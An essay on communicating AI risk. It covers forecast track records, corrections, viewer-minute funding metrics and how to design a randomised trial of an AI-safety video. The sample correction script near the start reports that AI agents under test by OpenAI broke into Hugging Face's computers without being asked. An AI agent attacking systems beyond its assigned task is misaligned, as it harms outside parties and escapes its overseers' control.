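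A long record of forecasts is a better measure of a forecaster's accuracy than any single result. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 57% if each partial hit counts as half. A presenter could keep a similar list on her website and link to it whenever she makes a new forecast.

She may still lose some trust when she corrects a mistake. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found in 2023 that when news outlets corrected their own errors on social media, people's beliefs became more accurate but they trusted the outlet less. She should accept that loss, as she does when she discloses who paid for a video.

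Suppose the biology presenter had told viewers in April 2026 that AI agents broke into other people's computers only in films. She could pin this correction to the old video and read it at the start of the next one:

"In April I told you that AI agents break into other people's computers only in films. I was wrong. This summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a company called Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack."

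I hadn't found a real case, and I took that as proof that it couldn't happen. I should have told you that companies were already testing how well their agents could hack.

Some of what I said still holds. Nobody was hurt, and the break-in doesn't prove AI is about to take over. But if I discouraged you from asking what the AI tools at your work can access, I hope you'll ask now.

I'll check this again in March. If investigators find that a person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, I'll correct this video too."

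## Measuring whether the audience is better prepared

A presenter who warns about AI on YouTube can see her video's views, viewing time, likes and comments, but none of these shows whether viewers now understand what an AI agent can do or are simply more frightened of it. If she later pins a correction, she can see how many people watched the video afterwards, but not how many of them changed their minds.

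### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Funders have the same figures to work with. The measure they have discussed most comes from Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Both are involved with Manifund, which has funded AI safety videos. They wanted an equivalent of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and proposed this unit:

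quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch collected views and lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watch 33% of a video unless the creator sent him better data. The other three terms are matters of judgement:

- Audience quality compares the average viewer with a person picked at random from the whole world, who counts as 1. Most audiences should score around 1 to 10, but an audience made up of just the US president could score a billion.
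- Fidelity combines how well the video conveys its message with how important that message is. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first AI safety YouTubers. If you would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is a quarter.
- Alignment is how closely the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

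As an invented example, suppose a 20-minute video costs $50,000 and gets 1,000,000 views, and people watch 33% of it on average. That makes 6.6 million minutes of viewing. Multiplying by ratings of 4 for audience quality, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment gives 9.9 million, or a score of 198 per dollar. A funder who halved the quality and fidelity ratings would get about 50 per dollar for the same video. One who kept the original quality and fidelity ratings but disliked the message enough to rate its alignment at −0.5 would get −132.

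Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels scored about 150 to 300 per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of viewing if spent paying people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 if spent promoting existing videos on YouTube. Those two figures are plain minutes, without the quality ratings that can raise a channel's score. Mox uses a similar figure to advertise its creator fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", meaning a chance to buy attention where it is cheap.

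### One creator, two scores

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, scored 18. He argued in the comments on the post that his score should be 389. He said Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent watching his clips by roughly a factor of ten, and had put his costs at $24,000 when Trazzi had worked for four weeks on a grant that paid $2,000 a week.

Abramovitch stood by the costs. He thought $26,000 would be even more accurate, since Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and leaving out unpaid work would let creators improve their scores by not paying themselves. That figure is more useful to a funder deciding whether to support Trazzi for another year, while Trazzi's $8,000 is more useful to a donor who wants to know what the grant has bought so far.

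They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had rated the TikTok clips at 0.1 overall. Trazzi rated them at 2, then halved that after realising he had used a more generous scale for fidelity than Abramovitch. Even with the lower rating, his score would be another ten times higher.

Miles also disputed the post's figures. He thought he had received about $300,000 in funding, not $1 million, and pointed out that the figures left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that the post understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

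These disputes are too large for a funder to safely use the scores to choose between channels. But creators could find the errors only because Abramovitch and Chen had published their data, and the two wrote in their post that it shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

### Attention is not learning

Even with corrected inputs, viewer-minutes would measure only attention. One commenter, lilly, compared counting them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another, Jeff Kaufman, doubted that a video's value grows in proportion to its length, and said he would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched an hour. Abramovitch answered that hardly anybody acts because of a one-minute clip. He said he ultimately wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, and that viewing time was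 an imperfect proxy for them.

80,000 Hours, the charity behind the AI in Context films, estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it hopes to recruit, and they probably pay less attention, but more of them would never have found the charity otherwise. Its first film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33. The charity thinks even the higher figure compares well with its other programmes, but says it has no good data on whether the films change what people do. 80,000 Hours (2025) also reported that it had cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships and paid adverts after an internal analysis of their impact.

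The alignment rating causes a different problem, because a video scores higher when it agrees with the funder. A presenter who fairly explains why some experts doubt the funder's favourite policy would lose points. The formula also doesn't directly measure accuracy. Drew Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in a title, and the formula would have counted the extra views in full unless the person scoring the video chose to mark down its fidelity.

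Counting the actions viewers take gets closer to what a campaigner wants. Trazzi praised the channel Siliconversations, whose video urging viewers to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. He had heard from people at ControlAI that its collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, led to far fewer emails. But people can send a ready-made email without learning anything, and a video that badly frightened them might produce many emails.

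Others count changes of opinion. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns through newspapers and magazines, surveys people before and after they see an article or video and reports the share who come to regard AI as an existential risk. Its founder said the average was 22%, and estimated from circulation figures that the group had converted 1.8 million people. This number may be useful to the group, but a reader who fully understood the article and still disagreed would count as a failure.

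Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, said that in his workshop on AI, the share of people who thought AI would matter as much as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. Nobody can mark that answer right or wrong. Researchers also tested people six months after they learned resuscitation from one of his films, and he said they did 29% better than people taught face to face. He has a stake in both results, but the second at least measures whether people could do something useful.

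### What researchers have tested so far

The hopes for *The AI Doc* went far beyond what these measures could confirm. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, Aza Raskin said that AI needed its own version of the nuclear war film *The Day After*. He wanted a moment when "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time". His co-host, Tristan Harris, hoped *The AI Doc* would provide it. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of the film, or a trial of any other AI safety video that followed up with viewers some weeks later.

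Existing tests cover parts of the question. Noah Wilson's pilot for *Effective AI Outreach* tested short explainers on 100 people and measured concern and support for regulation, which are the outcomes a campaigner wants to raise. The dial tests by Engagious recorded what people felt but not what they remembered. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, warnings changed what readers thought of AI's effect on society but not whom they held responsible for it, so a trial with only one question could easily miss or exaggerate an effect. The experiment on political creators by Chmel and colleagues is still the best model for a trial of videos.

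### A trial of one video

Suppose the biology presenter has finished her video about AI agents and work, and a funder will pay to test it. An outside researcher could run the trial like this:

1. Before anyone watches, the researcher publishes the questions, the main measure and the result that would count as failure. With five measures taken twice, there are ten chances of a fluke. If the measures were independent, a video that did nothing would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time.
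2. A survey company recruits people who watch science videos. The invitation doesn't mention AI, because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk aren't typical viewers.
3. Everyone answers a few questions about AI, mixed in with others about energy and health so that the subject isn't obvious.
4. A computer randomly assigns half of them to watch the AI video. The other half watch a video of the same length by the same presenter about, say, coral reefs.
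5. Both groups answer questions on knowledge, expectations, confidence, intended action and distress.
6. Four weeks later they answer them again and report what they have actually done.

The comparison video matters because people may change their answers just because they spent 20 minutes with a likeable presenter. *The As-If Machine* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people. One group spent about six minutes using an AI tool to write a personalised account of delayed medical care. A placebo group used the same tool to write about subjects such as meeting a celebrity, and a third group read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured. The placebo group allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the policy message from the effect of writing with an AI.

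Field used a closer comparison when he randomly assigned AI experts to read different texts. Some read a warning about AI or other technologies, and others read a magazine article about AI that never mentioned existential risk. The presenter could similarly compare her video with an ordinary video about AI. This would measure what the warning adds, whereas a comparison with the coral reef video would test whether her video works as a whole. Making both comparisons would require a third group.

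The researcher should analyse everyone who was assigned a video, including people who closed it halfway through, because otherwise the viewers it frightened most could be missing from the results. People also drop out between surveys. At the Harvard talk, 129 people answered the survey beforehand, and Kestin and Soares couldn't match 40 of them to any answers afterwards.

### What to ask

To measure knowledge, the researcher can ask viewers to judge whether statements are true or false. Half of the false statements should exaggerate the danger (for example, "Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would probably cause human extinction"), and half should play it down (for example, "AI agents have broken into other companies' computers only in simulations"). If all the false statements were reassuring, a viewer who believed every frightening claim would get full marks.

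Participants should also say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100%. The researcher can then calculate:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

Someone who is 80% sure of their answers on average but gets 60% of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This calculation would have helped show whether the extra confidence of the newcomers at the Harvard talk was justified.

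Expectations are harder to score because nobody knows the future. The researcher could ask participants how likely AI is to do most of their current tasks by 2030, and decide beforehand which range of answers published forecasts can support. The range will be wide, but it will exclude answers that express certainty either way.

Questions about action should separate useful steps, such as agreeing on a family password or asking an employer about its plans, from drastic ones, such as leaving a degree or cashing in a pension. As with the petitions, what people have done four weeks later matters more than what they said they would do.

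An average distress score can hide the people who most need help, so the researcher should also count how many people say that worry about AI has stopped them sleeping or working in the past week. If 2% of the comparison group and 4% of those who saw the AI video say so, the average changes only slightly, but among a million viewers that would mean 20,000 more people unable to sleep or work because of worry. Anyone who reports serious distress during the trial should get information on where to find support.

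A questionnaire may still not show whether people would cope with a real situation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a more practical test. Researchers gave some participants a general warning, then had everyone talk to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Participants reported their views before and after the conversation, so the researchers could compare how much the chatbot had changed each group's views.

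The presenter's trial could include something similar at four weeks. Participants might see a few realistic posts about AI, some backed by good evidence and some invented, and say which they believed and how they would check them. The true posts are essential because without them, a video that taught people to disbelieve everything would look like a success.

### How many people it takes

Small effects need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number in each group is:

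people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,600 people per group. Chmel and colleagues found a shift of roughly that size in policy views after people had followed creators for months, so one video could easily have a smaller effect on opinions. It should have a larger effect on knowledge of facts it has just explained, and detecting a difference of 0.3 would take only about 175 people per group.

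If a quarter of participants don't return after four weeks, the researcher needs to start with about 2,100 per group, or 4,200 in all, to detect a difference of 0.1. Paying each participant $6 for the first session and $2 for the second would cost about $31,500, plus the survey company's fee. A small channel can't afford that for every video, but the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators, and testing a typical video would cost about a third of that.

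Adjusting for people's answers to the initial questions can reduce the number of participants needed, by roughly half if those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones.

### How to read the results

The table shows what would indicate each outcome. Each entry describes people who saw the AI video compared with those who saw the other video.

| Measure | Alarm | Complacency | Preparedness |
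|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | More people believe false claims that exaggerate the danger | More believe false claims that play it down | Fewer believe either kind |
| Expectations | More answers above the range that forecasts support | More answers below it | More answers within it |
| Confidence | People are surer of exaggerated claims | People are surer of reassuring claims | Confidence is closer to the share they get right |
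| Action after four weeks | More drastic steps, or fear without any useful ones | Fewer useful steps | More useful steps and no more drastic ones |
| Distress after four weeks | Higher | Unchanged or lower | Little or no higher |

Real results will probably be mixed. If viewers are upset right after the video, but four weeks later have calmed down, learned something and acted sensibly, the presenter needn't worry much about the first reaction. If they know no more than the comparison group and are still losing sleep, she should re-edit the video, even if many people shared it.

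A fall in concern can be a sign of better preparation rather than complacency. Someone who began the trial certain that AI would take her job within months should end it less worried, while someone who had never heard of an AI agent may have good reason to become more concerned. The researcher should therefore separately analyze people who started above and below the range that forecasts support. Splitting the sample makes small effects harder to detect, so the researcher should plan this comparison before the trial begins.

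Finding no difference is informative only if the trial was large enough. With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so a result near zero means the video had very little effect. With 100 per group, it is about 0.28, so the trial could miss a useful amount of learning.

Support for the sponsor's policy shouldn't count towards the score in either direction, because a viewer can be well prepared and still think the policy is a bad idea. The researcher can still record it, since a funder will want to know.

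### A cheaper check

Even without a funder, the presenter can ask ten people who aren't fans to watch a rough cut. The next day, she asks each of them to explain it to her as they would to a friend, say how sure they are, and name anything they plan to do differently. Ten people are too few to show how common a reaction is. But if three of them say that AI has already killed someone, when the video only described a simulation, she knows which scene to change before releasing the video.

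Presenters could also share the cost of a proper trial. If eight of them each recruited 400 people, randomly assigned them to watch either an AI video or a comparison video, and asked everyone the same questions, the combined trial would have about 1,600 people in each group. They would learn whether their videos worked on average, though not which of the eight worked best.
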